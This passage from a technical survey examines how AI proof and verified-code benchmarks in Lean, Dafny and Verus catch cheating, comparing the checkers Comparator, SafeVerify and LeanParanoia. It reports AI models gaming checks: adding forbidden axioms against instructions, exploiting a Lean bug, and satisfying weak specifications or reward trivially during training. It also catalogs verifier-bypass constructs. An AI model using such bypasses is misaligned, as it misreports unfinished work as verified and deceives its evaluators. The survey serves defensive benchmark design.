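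The published procedure retries each step until Lean compiles the output or time runs out, and it lists no banned constructs. Taken literally, it would accept `sorry`, which compiles with a warning. The actual scripts seem to be stricter, because no system solved more than one of the 161 problems from start to finish, and a loop that accepted `sorry` would probably have passed most of them.

Thakur and colleagues worried more about a shortcut that uses no trusted construct. One problem asks whether a list is a palindrome with a sum of at most a given limit. When the specification stated this as an expression that Lean could evaluate, GPT-4o copied the expression into its program, which made the proof trivial. They therefore wrote their specifications in a form that Lean can't run as code. An axiom report wouldn't have exposed the copying, because the program was correct and its proof was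 valid.

### VeriBench's partial credit

A `sorry` lowers the score in Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* but doesn't disqualify a solution. The benchmark has 884 tasks in which an agent translates a Python program into Lean and adds tests, specifications and theorems. It measures whether the Lean file compiles, what share of the theorems avoid `sorry`, and how well the theorems cover those in a reference file. A language model judges the coverage.

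| System | Files that compile | Theorems without `sorry` | Coverage of reference theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 100% | 23.7% | 10.2% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 baseline | 31.0% | 28.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 20.6% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Leanstral v2 | 29.2% | 6.5% | 5.8% |

Both Codex and Claude Code would get a perfect score if the benchmark checked only whether files compile. Coverage matters because the agent chooses its own theorems and could prove several that are true of any program. Those proofs would pass both a ban on `sorry` and an axiom report.

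The example reference files use `native_decide` in their tests, so Hatfield's word list would reject them. An axiom report on their main theorems would reveal it only if those theorems also used it, because the report covers only what the named theorem depends on.

The quality of the reference files is less clear. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research states that every theorem in them closes without `sorry`, but also gives a "remaining sorry rate" of about 0.57 for the same set. The two statements conflict unless the rate measures something else.

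### When the running program differs from the proof

Unlike a mathematical proof, a verified program also has to run. Lean lets programmers replace a function's compiled code, mainly for speed, without changing the definition used in proofs. `@[extern]` substitutes a function from outside Lean, usually written in C, and `@[implemented_by]` substitutes another Lean function. Lean doesn't require a proof that the replacement behaves the same way as the original.

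Suppose a model writes a correct `larger` and proves it correct, but also marks `larger` as implemented by a function that always returns the first input. The theorem remains true of the definition and the axiom report lists nothing unusual, but the compiled program returns 1 as the larger of 1 and 2.

In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss noted that Lean contains hundreds of these replacements and that, unlike axioms, "these aren't even tracked". They affect the axiom report only when a proof runs compiled code, for example through `native_decide`, and even then the report shows only that the proof depends on that calculation. A faulty replacement is more harmful in such a proof because it can make Lean accept a false theorem.

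Even the standard axioms can cause trouble in code. `Classical.choice` lets a programmer define a function as "some value that meets the specification" without describing how to find one. The function meets its specification, but Lean can't compile it, so the programmer has to mark it `noncomputable`. The axiom report doesn't reveal this problem because it shows only a permitted axiom.

For verified code, a source scan can catch problems that the axiom report misses. The developer of SafeVerify, another tool that compares solutions with their tasks, described banning `implemented_by`, `partial` (which allows functions that may never finish), `unsafe` and `noncomputable` in submitted files. The developer called the word ban a "hack" and asked for something more robust. In Lean 4.29.0, a definition can use a noncomputable function without the `noncomputable` marker if that function has a compiled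 replacement, so a scan for the marker should also cover the replacement attributes.

Running the program on test inputs would catch some of these cases. Thakur and colleagues run tests on CLEVER's generated programs but exclude the results from the main score because tests can't establish correctness. That is a good reason not to replace proofs with tests, but requiring both would have made the score harder to inflate.

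### Disagreement over the axiom report

Rute argued in May 2025 that an official Lean checker should not depend on `#print axioms` or the function behind it, because they are "user-interface code with possible bugs". In Rute's view, a checker should find the axioms by going through the proof itself, using code maintained as carefully as the kernel.

The axiom report had been wrong before. Rute cited one bug in which it failed to show `sorry` and another involving `native_decide`. Thomas Zhu described a third, introduced in version 4.19.0, which could hide axioms when an earlier error had kept a declaration out of the kernel's records. Lean's release notes also record a fix for a bug that made the report ignore axioms mentioned by other axioms, so the report for a `native_decide` proof might not show `Lean.trustCompiler`.

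Mario Carneiro disagreed that people should avoid the function. He argued that, as written, it reports axioms correctly as long as the kernel built the records it searches. A checker can ensure this by first replaying the stored proofs through the kernel, as `lean4checker` does. According to Rute, `lean4checker` would have rejected the proofs in both cases he cited. The bugs are therefore a better reason to add a replay than to stop using the report.

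Even a replay doesn't establish that the expected theorem is there. Shortly before this discussion, users had found that DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, benefited from a bug that made Lean appear to accept a theorem that never reached the kernel. `lean4checker` wouldn't have detected this, because it checks the theorems it finds, not whether any expected ones are missing. DeepSeek's model used ordinary tactics, and Rute thought random trial during training could be enough for a model to discover such a bug and then repeat it.

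Stricter checks also take longer. Chris Bailey considered a full replay suitable for high-profile results but too slow for training or automatic grading. Lean's manual recommends different levels of checking for honest and malicious proofs. The manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, so by its standard a benchmark needs more than an axiom report.

### What LeanParanoia checks

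*LeanParanoia* combines the axiom report with checks for many of these other problems. A user gives it the name of a theorem, and it examines everything the theorem depends on:

| Category | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Unfinished proofs | `sorry` and gaps that Lean never filled in |
| Axioms | Anything except the three standard axioms, unless the user permits more |
| Compiled code | Native calculations, `extern`, `implemented_by` and similar replacements |
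| Restricted definitions | `unsafe` and `partial` |
| Data types | Altered constructors or recursors, the rules for building and using a type's values |
| Source text | Patterns such as `local instance` and `local notation` |
| Replay | Proofs that the kernel rejects when `lean4checker` runs them again |

The source patterns address examples like Rute's redefined `+`, but they can also reject a proof that uses local notation harmlessly. Users can exempt particular patterns or switch off whole categories.

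The documentation's sample output for a `native_decide` proof still shows the two old axiom names. The default allowlist should also reject the new axioms, but the separate check for native calculations may need an update. In the sample it detects `Lean.reduceBool`, which belongs to the mechanism that Lean 4.29.0 replaced.

LeanParanoia works without a trusted copy of the theorem statement, so it can't confirm that a solution proves what the task asked for. Its documentation warns that it "cannot guarantee complete soundness" and recommends checking critical proofs with a tool that compares the solution with the original task.

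## Comparator: a list of permitted axioms for Lean proofs

Comparator checks a Lean proof against a theorem statement and a list of permitted axioms, both supplied by the person who requested the proof. It rejects any proof that depends on an axiom not on the list, so a benchmark designer doesn't have to predict which trusted constructs a model might try.

Henrik Böving developed Comparator at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit behind Lean, with feedback from the team that runs AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. An early version of its documentation, Lean's *Comparator* (2025), warned that nobody had independently tested it. The Lean Language Reference has since called it the "gold standard" for checking proofs that may be malicious.

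### The challenge file and the solution file

The designer states the problem in a trusted challenge file. This example from the current documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, asks for a number greater than 37:

```lean
def large : Nat := sorry

theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

Both uses of `sorry` are placeholders. The solver writes a second file that repeats the two declarations and fills them in, for example by setting `large` to 38 and proving the theorem with `decide`. A configuration file tells Comparator what to check:

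| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `challenge_module` | `Challenge` | The designer's file |
| `solution_module` | `Solution` | The solver's file |
| `theorem_names` | `large_lt` | Theorems to prove |
| `definition_names` | `large` | Definitions that the solver must supply |
| `permitted_axioms` | `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | The allowlist |
| `enable_nanoda` | `false` | Whether to run a second kernel |

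The theorem `large_lt` must have exactly the same statement in both files. The solver chooses the value of `large`, so Comparator doesn't compare that value. It checks that the definition has the right name and type, that its safety level matches (a solver can't mark it `unsafe`, for instance), that the kernel accepts it, and that it depends only on permitted axioms.

Comparator originally had no `definition_names` setting. In October 2025 Böving said Comparator would reject a problem like this one, because filling in `large` changes a definition that the theorem uses.

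The setting matters for verified code, where the program is the definition and the specification is the theorem. A designer could ask the solver to write the function `larger` and prove that its result is at least as large as both inputs. A solver whose function always returned the first input could finish the proof only with `sorry` or another unlisted axiom, and Comparator would reject the submission.

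### How the check works

Rute (2025) asked about the design in *FRO's new verifier*, and Böving explained that Comparator assumes a trustworthy challenge file and a solution file that could be "arbitrarily evil". Most of its steps follow from that assumption.

Comparator first builds both files in a sandbox. A Lean file can run any code while Lean compiles it, so without the sandbox a malicious solution could edit the challenge file or Lean itself. The sandbox, a Linux tool called landrun, lets the build read the whole file system but write to little outside the project's build folder.

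A separate program, `lean4export`, then converts each compiled file into a simpler format. Compiled Lean files contain memory pointers that Lean follows without checking, so an attacker could use a corrupted file to take over the program that loads it. Since the exporter runs in its own sandboxed process, an attacker who took it over could send bad data to Comparator but couldn't print the verdict.

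Next, Comparator compares the theorem statement in the two files, along with every definition the statement uses, directly or indirectly. This catches Rute's redefined `+`, because the two statements refer to different operations. It also catches theorems that never reached the kernel, like the ones DeepSeek's prover appeared to prove, because they are missing from the exported solution.

Comparator then checks that the proof and everything it depends on use only axioms in `permitted_axioms`. Finally, it replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel, including the parts of Mathlib that the solution uses.

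The comparison and the axiom check are simple. Böving reported that the checker's logic is 176 lines of code, excluding the protective measures. Most of the running time goes into building and exporting the files.

### Guarantees and conditions

If Comparator accepts a solution, its documentation guarantees three things about each listed theorem:

1. It proves the same statement as the challenge.
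2. It uses no axioms outside the permitted list.
3. Lean's kernel accepts it.

These guarantees hold only if the designer can trust the challenge file, everything it imports, and the project's build settings. They also require that nobody has compiled the solution, or any other untrusted file, in the same environment beforehand, because that file could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must work, and the user must not run Comparator from a privileged account. The documented command guards against a known weakness in landrun that Linux 7.1 is due to fix.

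The kernel also has to be correct. Setting `enable_nanoda` to `true` relaxes this condition by running the proof through Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, so an invalid proof passes only if both kernels accept it. Lean (2026) lists further independent kernels and argues that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would reveal.

### Kernel bugs in the summer of 2026

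The condition about the kernel mattered on July 25, 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory. The proof contained no `sorry`. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

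According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the bug worked even through Comparator. An allowlist can't prevent this, because the kernel accepts a false theorem without any extra axiom. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and a separate, recently fixed one in Nanoda. Running two kernels therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

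Comparator's separation of processes did protect against other bugs. Patrick Hulin had found one a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), the malicious code has to run in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) cover six actual or possible soundness bugs, including both of these, and mark only two as affecting Comparator users.

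In September the developers fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted the invalid proof in one of the three cases. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), all three need deliberately constructed input, so a model writing ordinary proofs is unlikely to trigger them. But AI systems helped find several of these bugs, so benchmark designers can't assume that current models are incapable of such attacks.

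### SafeVerify

*SafeVerify* is an older tool that makes a similar comparison. It replays two compiled files, a target and a submission, through the kernel and checks that every declaration in the target has a counterpart in the submission with the same name, kind and type. It permits the same three axioms unless the user edits the list in its script.

With Comparator, the designer names each definition that a solver may change. SafeVerify instead allows a new body for any definition in the target file that depends on `sorry`. If a finished function `g` calls an unfinished function `f`, `g` also depends on `sorry`, so SafeVerify lets the solver rewrite `g` too, which the designer may not have intended.

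SafeVerify doesn't build the files in a sandbox, and it accepts their imports without checking them. Its documentation recommends compiling the files in a sandbox first. In May 2025, Mario Carneiro pointed out that a submission could import an unchecked second file controlled by the solver. SafeVerify's developer had designed it for single-file submissions, where this problem doesn't arise.

SafeVerify has the advantage of supporting several earlier releases of Lean, so people can recheck published proofs from systems such as DeepSeek-Prover V2, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover without first updating them to a newer release.

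### What SafeVerify rejected

In late 2025 Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, reported how many AI-written proofs compiled without `sorry` and how many of those passed SafeVerify:

| System | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
| Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

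SafeVerify rejected 39 of the 371 proofs, or about 11%. Most of the rejected proofs used `native_decide`, which the models had no instruction to avoid. Some uses were trivial, such as calculating that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In another case, a model answered a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition by having the computer count every possibility, which a human contestant couldn't do.

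Most of these rejections therefore reflect a choice about what counts as a proof, and few look like cheating. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which occasionally added its own axioms after Patel had told it not to. A check for `sorry` alone would have accepted those proofs.

### Benchmarks that use Comparator

In April 2026, the Lean FRO started lean-eval, a benchmark built around Comparator that collects hard theorems for AI systems to prove in Lean (Lean, 2026). According to the leaderboard's introduction, the problems should usually have a known proof on paper, and solutions must be correct but need not be readable.

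lean-eval counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution, and it requires both Lean's kernel and Nanoda to approve it. Solvers write in their own files and do not change the challenge, the configuration or a fixed connecting file. The benchmark is mainly mathematical, but Lean's submission rules also allow software-verification problems.

ByteDance's Seed Prover was first on Lean's leaderboard in June 2026 with 45 problems solved. By September, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover was first with 264. The benchmark accepts new problems, so the two figures don't measure progress on a fixed set.

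*FormalQualBench*, a set of theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD qualifying exam, also tells users to check every proof with Comparator. Its sample configuration permits the three standard axioms but leaves Nanoda off, so its results depend on Lean's kernel alone. The summer's bugs are a good reason to turn Nanoda on.

Others use Comparator as a second check. *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which grades students' Lean assignments, uses Comparator to confirm its verdicts. Axiom Math offers the tool on its *comparator* page as a "slower, more thorough" alternative to its own checker, though in early 2026 that service supported only Lean 4.21.0. PutnamBench has used SafeVerify for some of its leaderboard results.

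### Complaints about speed

Böving reported that Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a recent proof about an Erdős problem, with a compiled copy of Mathlib already downloaded. Kevin Buzzard had feared it would take an hour and found 20 seconds acceptable for a final check.

Comparator is too slow for many uses in training. Jannis Limperg explained that expensive GPUs sit idle while a checker works through each batch of proofs, and asked for an option to trust Mathlib instead of rechecking it. Rute added that without a fast and reliable checker, people will unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's ordinary interface.

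Böving described how Comparator could treat each theorem from a trusted library as an axiom and add it to the permitted list, so that the kernel would skip the library's proofs. But he declined to build this into the official tool, because "it passed Comparator" would then have more than one meaning. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name, so that a flaw in it wouldn't damage trust in the full one.

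A benchmark can use both kinds of check. A quick one can give a model feedback during its attempts, and Comparator can decide the final score.

### Complaints about setup and versions

In December 2025, Rute asked for users' experiences with Comparator and guessed that it had no users (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). Boris Alexeev, who had checked many AI-written proofs of Erdős problems, used his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable". Thomas Zhu said that the Seed-Prover team had not used Comparator or SafeVerify either. They looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and compared the theorem statement only for final submissions.

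Alexeev was put off by the rule against compiling the solution beforehand, since he compiles his files many times as he works. Chris Henson replied that a fresh copy of the project solves this. Rute argued that people should use Comparator even if they break the rule, because the attack the rule prevents is probably beyond current AI. That view was reasonable in 2025, but the kernel exploits of 2026 make it harder to defend for untrusted submissions.

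Comparator was also hard to install. Landrun runs only on Linux and needs the Go programming language, which nothing else in Lean requires. James Hanson also got repeated "incompatible header" errors because Comparator, the exporter and the project must all use matching versions of Lean. He eventually got it working by going back to an older release.

Kim Morrison responded in January 2026 by publishing matching versions of Comparator and the exporter and arranging for every later Lean release to have them too. The Lean release that lean-eval uses now includes Comparator, the exporter and Nanoda, and bubblewrap replaces landrun as the sandbox. This removes most of the version problem for new projects, but not for benchmarks that stay on an old release.

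Strict comparison can also reject valid proofs. Eric Wieser noted that identical text in two Lean files can produce slightly different internal statements, because Lean names some helper definitions automatically. The Seed-Prover team had a similar problem with a looser comparison, when a line added at the top of a file changed a theorem's internal form. They inspected those few cases by hand, which is manageable for a benchmark but not for training.

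### Changing the permitted list

The usual list permits only three of the seven axioms that Lean counts as standard. This suits most mathematics, but CombiBench states some of its problems with its own axioms. A designer using Comparator has to add them to `permitted_axioms`, and every solution may then rely on them. If one is false, Comparator will accept proofs that exploit it. Rute (2025) doesn't rule out extra axioms, for instance to state an important earlier result that would be too hard to prove in Lean, but says that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

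Native calculations are harder to permit because Lean now generates axiom names for them that a designer can't easily list in advance. Böving also warned that `native_decide` would be "as exploitable as ever" for anyone who allowed it. SafeVerify's documentation suggests a tool that replaces these calculations with explicit proofs that the kernel can check.

A list of three axiom names is easy to maintain, but the software that checks proofs against it needs regular work. Lean 4.34.0 moved the function that proof checkers use to replay a file, so the checkers' developers have to update their code. Challenge files also need maintenance, because a library update can change a definition they rely on. lean-eval supports two Lean releases and tests that its problems compile on both, but not that they mean the same thing in each.

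### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Comparator takes the challenge as given, so it will accept a valid proof of a badly chosen theorem. It would presumably have accepted Gemini's proof of the problem Hatfield's benchmark mislabeled as open. It would also accept x² + y² as a verified maximum under the weak specification in the University of Washington notes. Rute expects many challenges to contain mistakes, and points out that many proofs never had a challenge, so someone has to extract one from the finished solution. Böving considers doing this automatically with AI-written files a trap, because the whole check depends on a challenge people can trust.

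Open definitions add a further risk. Comparator's documentation describes a challenge to decide whether a conjecture is true or false. A solver can give the conjecture itself as the answer and then correctly prove that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, of every solution that supplies a definition.

### Checking code that will run

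None of Comparator's three guarantees covers the compiled program, so a solution can pass even if `implemented_by` replaces its compiled code. Such replacements are hard to detect in the compiled files that SafeVerify works on, so its developer resorted to a word ban. A benchmark for verified Lean code may therefore need a short denylist alongside its allowlist.

SafeVerify can reject definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, which is useful for programming tasks. Voss gives the example of an assignment to write a function that returns a prime larger than its input. A student could prove that such a function exists and then use `partial` to supply one that runs forever.

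Even with those bans, the program depends on Lean's compiler and the C compiler. Voss recalled a bug in which the C compiler removed an infinite loop and left the program's behavior undefined. He considers the behavior of compiled Lean code "orders of magnitude harder" to verify than a proof. In 2025 he advised against trusting proofs about running Lean programs in adversarial settings.

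## Benchmarks that span Dafny, Verus and Lean

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues released what was then the largest benchmark for verified code, with 12,504 specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean). In the task, which they call "vericoding", the model receives a formal specification and has to write both the program and its proof, whereas DafnyBench supplies the program. The procedure is the same in all three languages, but each language has its own list of forbidden constructs, and the lists are very uneven.

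The tasks come from older verification benchmarks such as DafnyBench and VERINA, from Python exercises, and from the documentation of NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The team also wrote a set called BigNum, which covers arithmetic on very large numbers. Language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another. After quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained for the experiments. The release also includes the rest, for research on repairing faulty specifications.

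### The loop and its results

Each task is a file divided into marked sections. Some sections are fixed, such as the preamble (the definitions a task relies on) and the specification. Others are blocks that the model fills with code, proofs and helper lemmas. Each attempt has five steps:

1. The model receives the file and returns one block for each gap.
2. A script puts the blocks into the original file.
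3. A validator searches the blocks for forbidden patterns.
4. The verifier checks the rebuilt file.
5. If either check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

A model gets five attempts at each task, or ten if the task is from BigNum.

The model never returns the specification, so it can't delete a postcondition or add a precondition. The benchmark therefore doesn't need the clause comparisons that MiniF2F-Dafny and AxDafny use. Bursuc and colleagues worried that a model might open a comment in one block and close it in a later one, which would comment out the specification between them. They report that no model tried this.

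Another possible gap in Lean is that the helper block comes before the theorem, so a helper could change the meaning of a symbol the theorem uses, as in Rute's example of a redefined `+`. Comparator would catch this, but the published loop has no such comparison.

Nine models took part in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
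|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks from a collection called FVAPPS, whose specifications are weaker. At least one model solved 41.8% of those.

As with the team's rerun of DafnyBench, one wrongly accepted solution from any model is enough to raise the combined figure. The gaps between languages are also hard to interpret, because translation changed the difficulty of some tasks. In one Dafny task, the specification calls a function that is meant to split text into lines but has no body. The model that translated the task into Verus added a body that returns the word "dummy" for every input.

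### Three prompts with three different lists

The prompts tell models not to bypass the verifier and give examples of what they mean. The last column lists some of the trusted constructs they don't mention:

| Language | Named in the prompt | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `{:axiom}`, `assume` | `{:verify false}`, `{:extern}`, `expect`, lemmas without a body |
| Verus | `assume`, `unimplemented!()` | `admit`, `external_body`, `axiom`, `assume_specification` |
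| Lean | `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `unsafe`, `Unchecked.cast`, `@[extern]` | `native_decide`, `@[implemented_by]`, `partial` |

The Verus list has the most serious gaps. It contains only two terms, `assume` and `unimplemented!()`. The second is an ordinary Rust macro that marks unwritten code and halts the program if it runs, so `assume` is the only Verus construct on the list. The false lemma in the `max` example from the Verus section contains neither term. The Dafny list omits `{:verify false}`, which even DafnyBench banned.

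The Lean list is the longest, but one of its entries, `Unchecked.cast`, looks like a mistake. Lean's function for converting a value to another type without a check is called `unsafeCast`. This probably makes little difference, since code that calls `unsafeCast` normally needs the `unsafe` marker, which is on the list.

The Dafny and Verus prompts also forbid "other verification shortcuts", so a model that used `admit` in Verus would still be breaking its instructions.

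The rules also differ in strictness. The Dafny and Verus prompts use "NEVER", so an `assume` breaks the rules even in an early Dafny attempt. The Lean prompts tell the model to "AVOID" bypasses at first and to "MINIMIZE" them during repairs. The model may use `sorry` in early Lean attempts to get useful error messages about the rest of the file, as F* programmers do with `admit`, so a `sorry` there is not evidence of cheating. The final version must contain none.

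### What the validator checks

The validator's patterns determine what the benchmark accepts, and they could be broader or narrower than the lists in the prompts. Bursuc and colleagues based the patterns on known bypasses and on cheating they saw in their own experiments. This is a sensible way to build a denylist, but it skews the list toward constructs that the models of 2025 happened to use.

The paper mentions `assume(false)` and `sorry` as examples but doesn't print the patterns, so it's unclear whether the validator rejects `external_body` or a Dafny lemma without a body. In the README for their release, Bursuc and colleagues warn that some scripts are stripped-down versions of the originals because they had to anonymize them for peer review. The released scripts therefore might not show exactly which rules produced the 2025 scores.

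They describe the prohibited behavior and say the validator caught some cases, but they also don't report how often it rejected a block, so it's hard to know how much the validator affected the scores.

A more direct way to learn what a checker catches is to give it solutions it should reject. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a post on an Ada programming forum, describes such a test. Its author submitted 26 tasks to the project in SPARK, a verifiable subset of Ada. The checker must also reject every one of the submission's deliberately bad solutions, including wrong programs, programs that use Ada's `pragma Assume`, and programs with verification switched off.

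The SPARK checker also fails any solution for which the verifier generated no checks. The author added this rule after making that mistake once. The rule detects when verification has been switched off, whatever construct caused it, but it wouldn't catch a single assumed claim in a file where the verifier still has other things to prove.

### Why the scan covers only the model's blocks

Every task initially has a trusted construct in place of the solution. In Dafny the placeholder is `assume false` or `assume {:axiom} false`, in Verus it is `assume(false)` followed by `unreached()`, and in Lean it is `sorry`. These placeholders let the team check that a specification is well formed before a solution exists.

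The model's blocks replace these placeholders, but some fixed sections of the file also contain trusted constructs. A Verus task about convolution, for example, includes a helper function whose body is `assume(false)` followed by the value 0.0. A scan of the whole rebuilt file would reject every solution to that task, even a correct one.

The problem is most common in BigNum, where Bursuc and colleagues flag 49 of the 62 Lean tasks because definitions in the preamble contain `sorry`. They flag only four other Lean tasks, three from APPS (a set of Python exercises) and one from DafnyBench. BigNum tasks supply different combinations of helper functions, so the `sorry` probably stands in for the body of a helper. Under the prompt's rules, models aren't allowed to modify or replace a `sorry` in the preamble.

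Lean's axiom report also covers the definitions used in a theorem's statement. If the statement uses a preamble function defined with `sorry`, the report lists `sorryAx` for every possible solution, even one with a complete proof. The report lists each axiom only once, so it can't show whether the model added another `sorry`.

Rejecting `sorryAx` would then make the task impossible, and permitting it would let the model prove anything. A better solution is for the benchmark designer to replace each unfinished function with a declared axiom of the same type and permit that axiom by name. Any `sorryAx` in the report would then have to come from the model.

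The missing definitions may also have lowered the BigNum scores, since a model can't prove much about a function with no definition. GPT-5 solved eight of the 62 Lean tasks, and no other model solved a task that GPT-5 didn't. Thirteen tasks have no flagged `sorry`, so all eight successes could have come from those. The team released a table of all 55,397 experimental outcomes, which should make this easy to check.

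*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis by one of the vericoding benchmark's co-authors, introduces Dalek Bench, a newer Lean benchmark that avoids the problem. Its 190 tasks come from a project that verifies a widely used cryptography library. Tan left out any theorem that depended on an unfinished proof elsewhere in the project, so a legitimate solution's axiom report should not contain `sorryAx`. The grader can then reject solutions that use forbidden axioms. It also rejects solutions that cite the project's own proofs of the helper lemmas, which the model is supposed to prove itself.

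### What the manual inspection can rule out

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful outputs for each combination of language and source, looking for anything that might count as cheating. They found nothing beyond what the validator had already caught. They also noted redundant lemmas in some Dafny and Lean solutions, which suggests that they read the helper code as well as the main function.

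A small sample can miss a problem even if it is common. Suppose a share p of the accepted solutions contains an undetected bypass. The probability that n randomly chosen solutions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share that the sample can't exclude at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five outputs, p is about 45%. If a check of five Verus solutions from APPS finds nothing wrong, for example, nearly half of all such solutions could still be fake.

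The Dafny tasks come from eight sources, so the reviewers read 40 Dafny outputs. For n = 40, the upper limit p is about 7%, which makes widespread cheating in Dafny unlikely. If 20% of accepted solutions from every source had contained a bypass, the chance of drawing 40 clean ones would have been roughly 1 in 7,500. Lowering p below 1% would take about 300 clean outputs.

The 7% figure weights each source equally, but the sources differ greatly in size. Based on the published success rates, APPS supplied about 31% of the accepted Dafny outputs but only an eighth of the sample. Reviewers found no bypasses in the five APPS outputs they checked, but five are too few to rule out a bypass rate of 45% in that source. If all the undetected bypasses were in APPS, that rate would amount to about 14% of all accepted Dafny outputs. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognized every bypass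 they saw.

The reviewers found far more problems in the specifications. Across the three languages, roughly 9% of the solved tasks they inspected had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. In these cases, the models had satisfied a specification that didn't match the original problem.

### The empty list

One Lean task, which comes from CLEVER, asks for a function that removes the duplicates from a list and sorts what is left. With the names changed for readability, its specification requires this:

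```lean
(∀ x, x ∈ output ↔ (x ∈ input ∧ output.count x = 1)) ∧ Sorted output
```

The first part is supposed to require that the output contain every element of the input exactly once. It actually requires that x be in the output if and only if x is in the input *and* appears once in the output. If x is missing from the output, it appears there zero times, so both sides are false and the condition holds.

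One model's solution returned the empty list for every input and still met the specification. No x is in the empty list, so the first part is true for every x, and an empty list counts as sorted. The proof was only a few lines long and contained no forbidden construct. Comparator would presumably have accepted it too.

Other wrong answers would also pass. In the task file's example, `[5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123]` should become `[0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]`, but `[2, 9]` also meets the specification, as does any other sorted selection of distinct numbers from the input.

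The example is in the file only as a comment. Running it as a test would have exposed the empty list. Bursuc and colleagues describe unit tests as an extra check after verification, but say they didn't apply the tests that came with FVAPPS. At least one model solved 13 of the 161 CLEVER tasks, so this single case is a noticeable part of the score.

The model followed the prompt's instruction to meet the specification, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But the benchmark counts the result as a verified program even though it can't be used to remove duplicates.

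### Training on weak specifications

Weak specifications are a bigger problem when developers train models on a benchmark. Tan trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 Dafny tasks that the vericoding benchmark had adapted from APPS. The model earned a reward of 1 for a program that verified and passed an anti-cheating check, 0.1 for one that passed the check and compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

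Tan then tracked the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks during training and found that much of the apparent progress was not real. One task required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification defined a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function.

Tan's anti-cheating check compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals and rejected constructs "including" `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. DafnyBench had listed the same two constructs in 2024. Tan describes no cases of the model using an unlisted construct such as `{:axiom}`, perhaps because the weak specifications already made reward easy to earn.

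To remove the worst tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark's experimental set on difficulty, how well the specification matched the problem, and how much of the solution it gave away. 1,149 tasks passed. Some of the others were rejected for being too easy rather than for having faulty specifications. But when Tan trained a model on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of the run.

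### AlgoVeri's rules

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, criticize the vericoding benchmark for giving different verifiers different problems or specifications of different strength. A task might require full correctness in one language and only a proof that array positions are valid in another. They therefore chose 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting methods, red-black trees and maximum flow, and had experts write matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

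For some of the hardest algorithms, they also used Lean to check the specifications, proving that each clause could be satisfied and that removing any clause would allow unintended behavior. These checks are useful, but the faulty specification from CLEVER would pass both, because the empty list satisfies each of its two clauses and removing either one allows more wrong answers. The experts who review the specification still have to catch that kind of error.

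AlgoVeri's prompts list more constructs than the vericoding prompts do:

| Language | Constructs named in AlgoVeri's prompt |
|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume`, `verify false`, `axiom`, `extern`, `expect` |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit`, `#[verifier::]` |
| Lean | `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `constant`, `partial`, `unsafe`, `@[extern`, `@[implemented_by` |

The Dafny list includes `expect`, which neither the other Dafny benchmarks nor `dafny audit` covers. It does not include missing bodies, `decreases *` or `{:only}`.

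In Verus, `#[verifier::]` covers a family of attributes, including `external_body` and the attribute that turns off termination checks. Banning the family is a good idea because the ban also covers attributes that Verus's developers add later. However, it also excludes harmless attributes, such as the one that gives the solver more time. It misses the `axiom` keyword, the `assume_specification` directive and the second spelling of `external_body`, because none of them starts with `#[verifier::`.

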